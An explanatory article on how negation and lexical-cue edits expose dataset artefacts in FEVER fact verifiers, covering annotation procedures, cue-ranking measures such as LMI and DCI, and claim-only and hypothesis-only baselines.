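# Negation and lexical-cue attacks on neural fact verification models

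## What a fact verifier does and how FEVER's claims were written

A fact verifier is a program that takes a factual claim and some evidence and labels the claim SUPPORTS, REFUTES or NOT ENOUGH INFO. Much of the research uses a single dataset, *FEVER* (Fact Extraction and VERification), released by Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues in 2018. It contains 185,445 claims that people wrote from Wikipedia sentences and then checked against Wikipedia.

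In a negation or lexical-cue attack, a tester changes a few words of a claim, works out the correct verdict for the edited version, and checks whether the fact verifier predicts it. Verifiers trained on FEVER often get the edited claim wrong, in good part because of how people wrote the dataset's claims.

### One claim, its evidence and its verdict

*Adversarial attacks against Fact Extraction and VERification* (Thorne and Vlachos, 2019) uses the FEVER claim "Bullitt is a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni." Wikipedia describes the film as "directed by Peter Yates and produced by Phillip D'Antoni", so the correct verdict is REFUTES. Nearly every word of the claim also appears in the evidence, so a program that only counted shared words would lean towards SUPPORTS. To reach the correct verdict, a verifier has to identify which name goes with "directed".

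About 17% of FEVER claims need evidence combined from several sentences. For example, to label "The Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA" as SUPPORTS, a verifier needs one sentence that places the riots in Los Angeles County and another that gives that county's population rank.

NOT ENOUGH INFO is the least intuitive verdict. Thorne and colleagues told their annotators to choose it for "Shakira is Canadian", even though Wikipedia describes her as a Colombian singer, because a person can hold two citizenships. They avoided the labels "true" and "false" because the verdicts describe how a claim relates to a text, and Wikipedia is not the only source worth consulting.

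A full system has to find its own evidence in Wikipedia, which *Combining Fact Extraction and Verification with Neural Semantic Matching Networks* (Nie, Chen and Bansal, 2018) puts at about five million documents. It usually finds relevant documents, picks sentences from them, and passes those sentences with the claim to a classifier, which gives the verdict. Most of the 23 teams in the first FEVER competition followed these three steps, according to *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018).

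The baseline system that came with the dataset searched with TF-IDF, a score that counts shared words and gives rare ones more weight. It fetched five pages and kept five sentences from them. On the development set, those sentences contained complete evidence for only 44% of the claims that needed any, so the classifier had to judge the rest without it.

The last step closely resembles natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another (the hypothesis). For example, "Several airlines polled saw costs grow more than expected" entails "Some of the companies in the poll reported cost increases". If the evidence is treated as the premise and the claim as the hypothesis, SUPPORTS, REFUTES and NOT ENOUGH INFO correspond to entailment, contradiction and neutrality. Designers of verifiers therefore adopted NLI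 models directly.

Fact verification differs from natural language inference more than the shared labels suggest. Thorne and colleagues took a model trained on the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), a collection of 570,000 sentence pairs, and ran it on FEVER claims with the correct evidence supplied. It reached 38.54% accuracy, while the same architecture reached at least 80% after training on FEVER. Differences in the text probably explain part of the gap. Malon (2019) reports in *Team Papelo* that FEVER's evidence sentences average 31 words, compared with 14 for SNLI's premises, and contain many more proper names. A classifier can often guess the SNLI label without reading the premise, and FEVER has a similar weakness.

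### How annotators wrote the claims

FEVER's 50 annotators, all native speakers of US English, worked in two stages, the first of which was writing claims. Each annotator received a random sentence from the opening section of one of about 50,000 popular Wikipedia pages and wrote several short claims, each about a single fact concerning the page's subject. To keep annotators from merely paraphrasing the sentence, the interface also showed a "dictionary" of opening sentences from the pages it linked to. For example, an annotator with a sentence about India's borders could use the entry on China to write that India shares a land border with the world's most populous country.

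The annotators then altered their own claims, and the dataset's weakness to negation starts with this step. The guidelines described six kinds of alteration, called mutations, using the example claim "Barack Obama toured the UK." The last column below shows what can be inferred about each altered claim if the original is true.

| Mutation | Altered claim | If the original is true |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase | President Obama visited some places in the United Kingdom. | True |
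| Negate | Obama has never been to the UK before. | False |
| Substitute something similar | Barack Obama visited France. | Undecided |
| Substitute something dissimilar | Barack Obama attended the White House Correspondents' Dinner. | Undecided |
| Make more specific | Barack Obama made a state visit to London. | Undecided |
| Make more general | Barack Obama visited a country in the EU. | True (the UK was then a member) |

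Negation is the only change that always makes a true claim false. A substitution may produce another true claim, as when "France" replaces the name of another country Obama visited. Negation is therefore the one reliable way for an annotator to make a true claim false, and it typically adds words such as "not" to the claim.

In trials, Thorne and colleagues found that most annotators had difficulty negating a claim except by adding "not". To discourage this, the team supplied more examples, put all six mutations on one screen, and made the interface highlight any altered claim that contained "not". The guidelines' own example of a negation avoids "not" but uses "never". These measures did not remove the link between negative wording and false claims. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) later found that phrases such as "did not" appeared mostly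 in claims labelled REFUTES, and they traced the pattern to how annotators had altered the claims.

In the second stage, annotators labelled the claims. They knew which page a claim came from but not which sentence, and they had two to three minutes per claim. Under the guidelines, they were to ask whether the selected sentences alone gave strong reason to believe the claim, or stronger reason to disbelieve it. They recorded the sentences that justified a SUPPORTS or REFUTES label, but recorded none for NOT ENOUGH INFO.

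Under FEVER's annotation rules, an article that introduces someone as an actor does not refute the claim that he was a lawyer, because a list of jobs need not be complete. The claim that a person appeared in a film is refuted only if the person was born after the film's release or made an acting debut well after it. Missing information therefore rarely refutes a claim, and by the same reasoning it cannot support a negated claim.

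The labels are good but not perfect. Five annotators each labelled the same 7,506 claims, and their agreement was 0.68 on Fleiss's κ, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Thorne and colleagues also checked 227 claims and found four wrong verdicts, but incomplete evidence was a more common fault.

### Class sizes and scores

The finished training set is lopsided.

| Split | SUPPORTS | REFUTES | NOT ENOUGH INFO |
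|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 80,035 | 29,775 | 35,639 |
| Development | 3,333 | 3,333 | 3,333 |

SUPPORTS makes up 55% of the training claims and REFUTES about 20%. The development set is balanced, so a verifier that always gives the same answer scores 33.3% on it. For the 2018 competition, the organisers merged the original development and test sets into a larger development set with 6,666 claims per verdict. Results "on the FEVER development set" may therefore be based on either 9,999 or 19,998 claims.

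Each Wikipedia page used to write claims belongs to only one split, which prevents a verifier from scoring higher by memorising facts about a page. But the same team wrote the claims for every split, so the same habits of phrasing appear in all of them. A verifier that learns these habits in training will score higher on the development set.

FEVER has two main measures. Label accuracy is the share of verdicts that are right. The FEVER score is the share that are right and also come with correct evidence where the verdict requires it. For *N* claims, with correct verdict $y_i$ and predicted verdict $\hat{y}_i$:

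$$\text{label accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i]$$

$$\text{FEVER score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i]\cdot c_i$$

Here $c_i$ is 1 if the correct verdict is NOT ENOUGH INFO, or if the system's chosen sentences include at least one complete set of evidence that the annotators recorded. Otherwise it is 0. A system that answers REFUTES to the *Bullitt* claim but cites a sentence about the film's car chase gets credit for label accuracy but not for the FEVER score. The FEVER score can therefore never exceed label accuracy. The original baseline had 50.91% label accuracy on the test set and a FEVER score of 31.87%.

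Neither the FEVER score nor label accuracy, measured over a whole system, cleanly shows how well the verifier judges claims against evidence. Thorne and colleagues examined 961 of their baseline's errors by hand and found that in 58% of them the search had retrieved no correct evidence. Editing a claim may also change what the search retrieves, because the claim is the search query. Researchers who want to test the verifier alone therefore give it oracle evidence, the sentences that human annotators chose, instead of the system's search results. The FEVER score and label accuracy are then the same.

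Annotators recorded no evidence sentences for NOT ENOUGH INFO claims, so researchers who test a model on oracle evidence must choose substitutes. Thorne and colleagues tried a random Wikipedia sentence and, alternatively, a sentence from the page closest to the claim. Under oracle conditions, their better model scored 88.00% with random sentences and 80.82% with sentences from the closest page, presumably because an irrelevant sentence is easy to spot. In the full system the order reversed, with FEVER scores of 23.53% for the random method and 32.57% for the closest-page method. An oracle score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which method was used.

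### The verifiers

Most of the early attack results come from five model designs. All five date from 2016 to 2018, before the large language models now in use, and their scores are of historical interest.

*A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference* (Parikh, Täckström and colleagues, 2016) introduced decomposable attention, the baseline's classifier. This model matches each word of one sentence to related words in the other, compares the matches separately and adds up the results. In its basic form, it ignores word order. ESIM, described in *Enhanced LSTM for Natural Language Inference* (Chen, Ling and colleagues, 2016), matches words only after processing each sentence forwards and backwards with a recurrent network, which carries information from word to word. Nie and colleagues used NSMN, a modified ESIM, for all three steps of their system, which won the 2018 competition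 with a FEVER score of 64.21%.

Malon's system, the Papelo entry in the same competition, fine-tuned a transformer that OpenAI had pretrained on books, and it judged one evidence sentence at a time. A transformer uses attention to compare the words of its input directly with one another. BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) is also a transformer. It was pretrained on unlabelled text using the context on both sides of a word, and it needs only one extra output layer to become a classifier. When used as a verifier, it takes the claim and the evidence as input in one string, with a marker between them.

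### Three kinds of edit

Attackers alter a claim mainly by adding or removing a negation, swapping a word for its opposite, or inserting words associated with one verdict in the training data. An edit is label-flipping if it reverses the correct verdict on the same evidence, and label-preserving if the correct verdict stays the same.

In the simplest case, Thorne and Vlachos negated the *Bullitt* claim to get "Bullitt is not a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni". The Wikipedia sentence that refuted the original claim supports this one. They also reworded the original as "There is a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni, it is called Bullitt", which keeps the label REFUTES. Comparing a model's results on the two versions helps show whether it has trouble with negation or with any unfamiliar wording.

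The FEVER guidelines give "Water occurs artificially" as a claim refuted by a sentence that mentions water occurring in nature as snow and glaciers. Replacing "artificially" with its opposite, "naturally", changes the verdict to SUPPORTS without adding or removing a negation.

The remaining kind of edit can preserve a claim's meaning. FEVER contains the claim "Lily James has been on TV", which Wikipedia supports through her part in the series *Just William*. Rewriting it as "Lily James did not fail to appear on TV" makes it clumsier but keeps it true, so the verdict remains SUPPORTS. However, a verifier that has learned to treat "did not" as a sign of REFUTES is likely to get the rewritten claim wrong.

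## Finding the words that give a verdict away

To attack a verifier with a phrase such as "did not", a tester first has to know which phrases are associated with a verdict in the training claims. Counting finds the negations most people would guess, as well as phrases few would guess, such as "yet to" and "at least one". The tester splits every claim into n-grams (runs of *n* consecutive words, so a bigram has two), counts how often each occurs under each verdict, and ranks them without looking at the evidence. Ranking is the hard part, because a phrase can be strongly associated with a verdict but rare, or common but only weakly associated with one. The measures below weigh frequency and strength of association differently.

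### Conditional probability and local mutual information

The simplest measure is the probability of a verdict *l* given that a phrase *w* occurs:

$$p(l|w) = \frac{\text{count}(w,l)}{\text{count}(w)}$$

A value of 0.83 for "did not" and REFUTES means that 83% of the occurrences of "did not" are in REFUTES claims. The value ignores how often a phrase occurs, so a phrase that occurs only once always scores 1. Schulte, Binau and Derczynski (2020), in *Maintaining Quality in FEVER Annotation*, counted 14,320 single words and bigrams in FEVER's training claims and found that 12,126 of them, about 85%, occur with only one verdict. None of those 12,126 appears in more than 1% of claims. A list sorted by this value, p(l|w), would rank thousands of chance associations above "did not".

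Schuster and colleagues therefore ranked bigrams by local mutual information (LMI):

$$\text{LMI}(w,l) = p(w,l)\,\big[\log p(l|w) - \log p(l)\big]$$

Here p(w,l) is the number of times *w* occurs in claims with verdict *l*, divided by the number of occurrences of all n-grams in the dataset. The term p(l) is the share of all those occurrences that fall under verdict *l*. The bracket, which equals the logarithm of p(l|w)/p(l), is zero if the phrase goes with the verdict no more often than chance and grows as the link tightens, while the factor in front of it favours common phrases. These are the ten bigrams with the highest LMI for REFUTES in the training set, with LMI in millionths:

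| Bigram | p(REFUTES given bigram), training | p(REFUTES given bigram), development | LMI, training | LMI, development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| did not | 0.83 | 0.90 | 1478 | 1038 |
| yet to | 0.90 | 0.96 | 721 | 743 |
| does not | 0.78 | 0.68 | 680 | 243 |
| refused to | 0.87 | 0.97 | 638 | 679 |
| failed to | 0.88 | 0.96 | 613 | 220 |
| only ever | 0.86 | 0.82 | 526 | 350 |
| incapable being | 0.89 | 0.96 | 511 | 732 |
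| to be | 0.50 | 0.65 | 438 | 454 |
| unable to | 0.88 | 0.95 | 369 | 346 |
| not have | 0.78 | 0.92 | 352 | 211 |

"Incapable being" presumably stands for "incapable of being", which suggests that the team dropped some short words before counting. Eight of the ten bigrams have negative meanings, but only three contain "not", so the highlighting of "not" in the annotation interface would have missed the other five.

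### How rare "did not" is

LMI values are hard to interpret on their own, but the formula can be run backwards. The share of REFUTES among the training claims is 0.205. If bigrams are spread over the verdicts roughly as claims are, and the logarithm is natural, then for "did not":

$$p(w,l) = \frac{0.001478}{\ln(0.83/0.205)} = \frac{0.001478}{1.40} \approx 0.00106$$

$$p(w) = \frac{0.00106}{0.83} \approx 0.0013$$

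"Did not", the strongest cue in FEVER, accounts for about 0.13% of all bigrams, or one in 790. This assumes a natural logarithm, because Schuster and colleagues do not state the base; with base 2 the share would be about one in 1,100. An eight-word claim contains seven bigrams, so at the higher share "did not" would appear in a little under 1% of claims of that length.

By the same calculation, "did not" makes up about 0.12% of bigrams in the development set. The phrase is nearly as common there as in training, but its LMI is 30% lower. Most of that drop comes from p(l), because REFUTES is less surprising when a third of the claims have that label.

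Class sizes also distort the training column. In training, 90% of claims containing "least one" (from "at least one") are labeled SUPPORTS, and 90% of those containing "yet to" are labeled REFUTES. "Least one" is also slightly more common, by the backward calculation from LMI. Its LMI is only 269, compared with 721 for "yet to", because SUPPORTS already makes up 55% of the training claims, so a 90% link to it is a much smaller departure from chance. Comparing LMI values across verdicts on an unbalanced dataset therefore makes the cues for the smallest class look stronger than they are.

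Class balance also explains much of the change in p(l|w) between the two splits. If "did not" kept the same frequency within each verdict but the three verdicts became equally common, its p(l|w) for REFUTES would rise from 0.83 to between 0.85 and 0.93, depending on how the remaining 17% divides between SUPPORTS and NOT ENOUGH INFO. The development figure is 0.90. For "least one", rebalancing would lower p(l|w) for SUPPORTS from 0.90 to between 0.77 and 0.80, and the development figure is 0.77. Both changes can be explained without assuming that people wrote the two splits differently.

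### Cues for the other two verdicts

The cues for SUPPORTS and NOT ENOUGH INFO are weaker. These are the top five for each:

| Verdict | Bigram | LMI, training | p(verdict given bigram), training | p(verdict given bigram), development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUPPORTS | united states | 271 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| SUPPORTS | least one | 269 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| SUPPORTS | at least | 256 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| SUPPORTS | person who | 162 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
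| SUPPORTS | stars actor | 143 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| NOT ENOUGH INFO | worked with | 221 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| NOT ENOUGH INFO | s name | 99 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| NOT ENOUGH INFO | award winning | 98 | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| NOT ENOUGH INFO | wyatt earp | 96 | 0.42 | absent |
| NOT ENOUGH INFO | finished college | 86 | 0.68 | 0.42 |

Vague wording such as "at least one" is hard to refute, so its link to SUPPORTS makes sense. "Wyatt Earp" instead reflects which pages the annotators happened to work on, and it is useless outside the training set because FEVER puts each page in only one split. "Will Ferrell" and "Tim Rice" are also among the top ten cues for NOT ENOUGH INFO and vanish in the development set.

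Every cue is worth checking on a second split. Schuster and colleagues did this by correlating p(l|w), the probability of label l given bigram w, between the training and development sets. For the 50 to 100 highest-ranked bigrams for REFUTES and SUPPORTS, the correlation was between 0.8 and 0.5, and it dropped at around rank 400. The correlation for NOT ENOUGH INFO was less stable.

LMI has a weakness of its own, which is that sheer frequency can carry an uninformative phrase up the list. "To be" comes eighth for REFUTES although only half of its occurrences are in REFUTES claims. The problem is worse in the SNLI corpus. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, found that the top LMI bigram for contradiction was "in the". It occurs 33,127 times and goes with contradiction 42% of the time, when chance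 would give 33%. His remedy is to replace the frequency term with its logarithm:

$$\text{LF-LMI}(w,l) = \log(\text{count}(w,l))\cdot\log\left(\frac{p(l|w)}{p(l)}\right)$$

The logarithmic version ranks "nobody is" first. The phrase occurs only 1,784 times, but always with contradiction. The top 15 bigrams include five explicit negations, compared with one under plain LMI. However, the score no longer tracks how many examples a phrase affects, so a model may gain little by learning a high-scoring phrase.

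### Productivity, coverage and utility

To measure how useful each cue would be to a model, Schulte and colleagues adapted three measures that Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao had applied in 2019 to the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task (ARCT), in which a system picks which of two unstated assumptions makes an argument work. In these measures, $\alpha_w$ is the number of claims that contain cue *w*, *n* is the number of claims and *m* is the number of verdicts.

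Productivity is the share of those claims that carry the cue's most common verdict. Coverage is the share of all claims that contain the cue, and utility is productivity minus what blind guessing would score:

$$\pi_w = \frac{\max_l\,\alpha_{w,l}}{\alpha_w} \qquad \xi_w = \frac{\alpha_w}{n} \qquad \rho_w = \pi_w - \frac{1}{m}$$

In the first formula, $\alpha_{w,l}$ is the number of claims that contain *w* and have verdict *l*. Subtracting 1/*m* makes productivity comparable between tasks with different numbers of possible answers. A productivity of 0.5 is no better than chance in ARCT, which has two possible answers, but is better than chance in FEVER, which has three.

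Productivity is only meaningful when the verdicts are equally common. In FEVER's raw training set, a word unrelated to the verdict would have a productivity of 0.55, the share of SUPPORTS claims, and a real REFUTES cue would look weaker than it is. Other claim sets are less balanced. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) includes a test set of 100 claims from AVeriTeC, a collection of real-world claims. Always answering REFUTES would score 66% on that set, so even the word "the" could look like a strong cue there.

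Schulte and colleagues balanced the three classes by randomly discarding claims from the larger ones until all were the same size. They repeated this ten times to make use of the discarded claims. They rejected duplicating claims from the smaller classes or weighting the classes, because both inflate the productivity of rare cues that occur only in the smallest class.

| Cue | Coverage | Productivity |
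|---|---|---|
| a | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| is | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| in | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| the | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| was | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| not | 0.04 | 0.86 |
| only | 0.04 | 0.90 |

The five most common words have a productivity close to the minimum of 0.33, so they are almost useless for predicting the verdict. "Not" and "only" are strong predictors, but each occurs in about 4% of claims, and no other cue with similar coverage came near their productivity. Words such as "to" (0.53 for REFUTES) and "and" (0.49 for SUPPORTS) fall in between.

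Schulte and colleagues ranked the words by the harmonic mean of utility and coverage. This put "to" first, with 0.10, and placed "not" and "only", with 0.07 each, behind "an", "and" and "is". However, "not" and "only" are the two words that would help a model most. If a model uses one cue and guesses blindly on every other claim, its gain in accuracy is exactly coverage times utility. That product is 2.2 percentage points for "only", 2.1 for "not", and about 1.3 each for "to" and "is".

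### Dataset-weighted cue information

Schulte and colleagues also devised a measure of their own, dataset-weighted cue information (DCI), which compares two verdicts at a time. They first find how a cue's occurrences divide between the two verdicts, adjusting for class size. If those shares are $N_1$ and $N_2$, the measure combines an information term with a frequency term:

$$\lambda_h = 1 + \sum_i N_i\log N_i \qquad \lambda_f = \left(\frac{\alpha_w}{n}\right)^{1/s} \qquad \text{DCI} = \sqrt{\lambda_h\cdot\lambda_f}$$

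With logarithms to base 2, the information term is 1 for a cue that occurs with only one verdict and 0 for a cue that divides evenly among the verdicts. The frequency term is the *s*-th root of coverage, with *s* = 3 for English. The cube root makes the penalty for rarity mild, so a cue 100 times rarer than another has a frequency term only 4.6 times smaller.

They applied DCI to single words and to skip-grams, word sequences that can leave out up to two words in between. Skip-grams suit FEVER because they can pass over the many names in its claims. "Only" had the highest score, 0.58 for separating SUPPORTS from REFUTES, followed by "not", with 0.57 for separating REFUTES from NOT ENOUGH INFO. "Incapable", "person" and the pair "There … a" (as in "There is a movie") also scored near the top. Few high-scoring patterns separated SUPPORTS from NOT ENOUGH INFO.

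DCI is good for finding suspicious patterns, including ones with gaps that a bigram count would miss. It does not show which of the two verdicts a cue is associated with, and unlike the product of coverage and utility, it cannot be converted into accuracy.

### Is FEVER's bias strong or weak?

Schuster and colleagues describe the cues in FEVER as strong. Schulte and colleagues conclude that the dataset is "somewhat free" of superficial artefacts, though they acknowledge that this fits poorly with the earlier finding. The two teams largely agree on which words are suspicious, since the phrases with the highest LMI match those with the highest DCI, but they disagree about how much those words matter. Schulte and colleagues base their milder conclusion on coverage.

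They compare FEVER with ARCT, where "not" has a productivity of only 0.61 but a coverage of 0.64. Multiplying coverage by utility gives a gain of about 7 points in ARCT and 2 in FEVER, although coverage is not quite the same quantity in both because the datasets are built so differently. FEVER's bias does look mild compared with ARCT's, where BERT's accuracy fell from 77% to 50%, or chance, once the cues were removed.

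The coverage argument can be tested with arithmetic. Take a balanced set and a program that answers REFUTES whenever a claim contains "not" or "only" and guesses at random otherwise. If no claim contains both words, its accuracy is:

$$0.333 + 0.04\times(0.86-0.333) + 0.04\times(0.90-0.333) \approx 0.377$$

A slightly better program would answer SUPPORTS on the claims that contain neither word, since fewer of those are REFUTES. In a balanced set of 300 claims, 24 would contain one of the words, and about 21 of those would be REFUTES. Answering SUPPORTS on the other 276 would get between 97 and 100 of them right, for a total accuracy of about 40%. That is the highest accuracy possible using only these two words, and it is far below the 61.7% that BERT reached on FEVER from the claims alone.

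Schulte and colleagues are therefore right that the famous cues can add little to a model's overall score. But this does not show that FEVER is nearly free of giveaway cues, because something else in the claims must account for the other 20 points or so. Part of it may be general knowledge that BERT brings from pretraining. Much of the rest probably comes from many weaker cues, which look harmless when words are ranked individually.

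Schuster and colleagues searched the development claims for the 1,000 bigrams with the highest training LMI for each verdict. Of the REFUTES claims, 34.3% contained at least one REFUTES bigram. The corresponding figures were 32.8% for SUPPORTS and 16.2% for NOT ENOUGH INFO, so about 28% of all development claims contain a phrase associated with their correct verdict. The lists are noisy, however, and on the most natural reading of their figures, only 59.5% of the claims that contained a REFUTES bigram were REFUTES. A trained classifier can do better than a list because it weighs several weak cues in the same claim against one another.

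Coverage can also understate how exposed a verifier is to attack, because it measures how much a cue can help on claims as the annotators wrote them. An attacker can put "did not" into any claim, as in the rewritten claim about Lily James, so the cue's coverage can reach 100% in a set of edited claims. The risk then depends on how strongly the model associates the phrase with REFUTES, and a productivity of 0.86 is more informative about that than a coverage of 0.04.

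Low coverage also makes the weakness harder to notice. If 4% of the claims in a test set contain "not", a verifier that got them all wrong would lose at most 4 points of accuracy. The same problem affects natural language inference. *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (2025) cites earlier work by Hossain and colleagues, who found that the standard corpora contain few negations and that many of these can be deleted without changing the label.

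### Danish, Czech and newer claim sets

Cues depend on who wrote the claims and how, so a list made for English FEVER cannot simply be translated. For *DANFEVER*, Nørregaard and Derczynski (2021) followed the FEVER guidelines to produce 6,407 Danish claims from Wikipedia and the encyclopedia Den Store Danske. A Czech team used a similar method to write 3,097 claims, with 2.2 million Czech News Agency articles for evidence, and examined the claims for spurious cues.

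| | English FEVER | Danish |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 185,445 | 6,407 |
| SUPPORTS | 50.3% | 48.8% |
| REFUTES | 23.2% | 33.6% |
| NOT ENOUGH INFO | 26.4% | 17.6% |

Nørregaard and Derczynski published no ranking of the phrases that give away a verdict in their Danish dataset. Two teams of two people wrote and labelled its claims, whereas FEVER had 50 annotators, so one person's habitual phrasing could appear in a large part of the set. Schulte and colleagues warn about this problem and recommend a strict cap on how many items each annotator contributes. They also suggest checking for superficial patterns while annotators are still writing claims, and asking them to rephrase claims that show these patterns.

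Names may be a bigger problem in Danish than in English. "Finland" occurs 184 times in the Danish claims and "Donald Trump" 110 times. If each occurrence is in a separate claim, "Finland" appears in 2.9% of the set, a little less than the share of FEVER claims that contain "not". The name would become a cue if the claims about Finland leaned towards one verdict.

The measures are also less reliable on small sets. After balancing, the Danish set has 3,381 claims, so a word with 1% coverage appears in about 34 of them. The share of those claims under any one verdict has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so a neutral word could easily have a productivity above 0.40 by chance. In FEVER's balanced training set, a word with the same coverage appears in about 890 claims, and the standard error is 1.6 points. The problem is worse in the Czech set, which is smaller than the Danish one.

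Cue rankings of claim sets from 2025 or 2026 are hard to find. Román Jaimes's ranking is recent, but it covers image descriptions in SNLI, where the phrases that signal contradiction include "is sleeping" and "a cat". Those phrases are unlikely to matter in encyclopedic claims, so a tester with a new claim set has to count its cues separately.

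## Measuring how much the claim alone reveals

Ranking phrases one at a time doesn't measure how much a model could gain from all of them together. To measure that, a tester trains a claim-only classifier on claims and their verdicts, without any evidence. If it predicts the verdicts of new claims better than chance, the claims alone carry information about the verdict. On FEVER, such classifiers get about 60% right, compared with 33% for random guessing.

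### The procedure

1. Remove the evidence from every training example, keeping the claim and its verdict.
2. Train a model on those claims, with the same architecture as the verifier.
3. Test it on claims it has not seen, preferably about different subjects.
4. Compare its accuracy with that of always giving the most common verdict, and with that of the same architecture trained and tested with evidence.

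The baseline in step 4 has to come from the test set. It is 33.3% on FEVER's balanced development set, or 50% if the tester drops the NOT ENOUGH INFO claims, but it can be far higher on an unbalanced set. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the equivalent test on ten NLI datasets by training a model on hypotheses without premises. On one of them, Add-one RTE, the model scored 85.27%, the same as always giving the most common label, so it had learned nothing useful.

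Since 55% of FEVER's training claims are SUPPORTS, a classifier will lean towards that label when a claim offers no other clue, which lowers its accuracy on a balanced test set. Published claim-only scores on FEVER therefore probably understate how much the claims reveal about their labels.

The tester also has to avoid tuning on the test claims. FEVER's test labels are hidden, so Schuster and colleagues reported scores on the development set. They chose their settings on a fifth of the training claims, then retrained on the full training set.

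### Scores on FEVER

The main published claim-only scores for FEVER are from 2019 and 2020 and are now dated. Schuster and colleagues trained BERT and InferSent, an older model that reads a sentence in both directions with a recurrent network and passes a summary to a small classifier. Thorne and Vlachos (2020), in *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation*, trained RoBERTa, a version of BERT with improved pretraining, with and without evidence.

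| Model | Verdicts | Chance | Claim only | With evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InferSent, random word vectors | 3 | 33.3% | 54.1% | not reported |
| InferSent, GloVe word vectors | 3 | 33.3% | 57.3% | not reported |
| BERT | 3 | 33.3% | 61.7% | not reported |
| RoBERTa | 3 | 33.3% | 61.50% | 88.93% |
| RoBERTa | 2 | 50% | 79.09% | 92.24% |

Schuster and colleagues compared their claim-only models with two models of other designs that also read evidence. Decomposable attention scored 52.1%, less than the weakest claim-only model, and NSMN scored 69.7%, only 8 points more than claim-only BERT. The comparison probably favors the claim-only models. Decomposable attention's score is close to the 50.91% that FEVER's full baseline system scored on the test set, which suggests that the evidence-reading models relied on whatever evidence the search retrieved.

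Thorne and Vlachos compared the same architecture with and without evidence, and the gap was 27 points. One way to express this is as the share of the distance from chance to the evidence-reading score that the claim alone covers:

$$\frac{61.50-33.33}{88.93-33.33}\approx 0.51 \qquad \frac{79.09-50}{92.24-50}\approx 0.69$$

With two verdicts instead of three, a claim-only model closes more of the gap between chance and the score with evidence, which fits the finding that cues for NOT ENOUGH INFO are the weakest. The choice of evidence probably contributes too. For NOT ENOUGH INFO claims, Thorne and Vlachos took random sentences from the closest Wikipedia page. If a model can recognise these as off-topic, its three-verdict score with evidence rises even though it judges claims no better.

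### The same test in natural language inference

The method came from NLI, where three teams published it in 2018. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta et al., 2018) used fastText, a simple classifier based only on the words and bigrams in a text. Given only the hypotheses, it labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a similar corpus with more varied sources, it scored 53.9% on genres in the training data and 52.3% on new genres, compared with about 35% for that baseline.

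Poliak and colleagues used InferSent and covered more kinds of dataset. It beat the most common label on six of the ten:

| Dataset | Origin of the hypotheses | Most common label | Hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | People wrote them for each label | 34.28% | 69.00% |
| MultiNLI (development set) | People wrote them for each label | 35.45% | 55.52% |
| SPR | Templates filled from existing annotations | 65.44% | 86.57% |
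| SciTail | Science questions turned into statements | 60.04% | 66.56% |
| JOCI | Programs generated them | 57.26% | 62.61% |
| FN+ | Programs swapped in paraphrases | 57.48% | 61.11% |

Hypotheses that people wrote to order revealed the most about their labels relative to chance, and FEVER's annotators also wrote their claims to order. In both NLI corpora, annotators had to write a contradiction for every premise, and negation was an easy way to do it. Gururangan and colleagues found that "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" were strong signs of contradiction. For the premise "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock", one annotator wrote that a woman is not taking money for any of her sticks.

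Annotators also left clues unrelated to negation. SNLI's premises are photo captions, which usually describe people doing things, so annotators often contradicted them by writing that the person was asleep. Three of the ten words that Poliak and colleagues found most closely tied to contradiction refer to sleeping. Length was also a clue. Half of the SNLI hypotheses with 12 or more words were neutral, because annotators tended to add a purpose or reason that the caption neither confirmed nor ruled out.

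Some of the cues may have come from the instructions to annotators. SNLI's guidelines gave "There are animals outdoors" as an example of entailment, and "animal" and "outdoors" are among the strongest signs of entailment in the corpus. Gururangan and colleagues suspect the example primed the annotators. FEVER's guidelines illustrated negation with "never", which could have had the same effect.

Few words in FN+ revealed the label, but its grammatical errors did. Its creators made non-entailed hypotheses by replacing a word with a bad paraphrase, which often left the sentence ungrammatical. Poliak and colleagues checked 100 hypotheses that the model had labelled correctly, 50 for each label, and found that 88% of the entailed ones were grammatical, compared with 20% of the non-entailed ones. Editing claims by program can create the same problem if one kind of edit produces clumsier sentences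 than another.

### World knowledge or wording

A claim-only classifier can succeed by using patterns in wording or by using knowledge about whether the claim is true. Poliak and colleagues found signs of the second in SPR, a dataset whose hypotheses attribute properties to the participants in an event. Without seeing the premise, their model accepted "Experts were sentient" and rejected "The campaign was sentient", judgments that require only some knowledge of what experts and campaigns are.

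World knowledge is harder to set aside in fact verification than in NLI. Poliak and colleagues cite Glickman and Dagan's 2005 argument that asking about entailment is meaningful only when the hypothesis is not a world fact, which would exclude "Paris is the capital of France". Nearly all of FEVER's claims are about world facts.

To estimate how much world knowledge contributed, Schuster and colleagues trained a claim-only InferSent classifier twice. It scored 57.3% when it started from GloVe word vectors, which were pretrained on a very large body of text, and 54.1% when it started from random vectors. They conjectured that world knowledge was not the main reason for the classifier's success.

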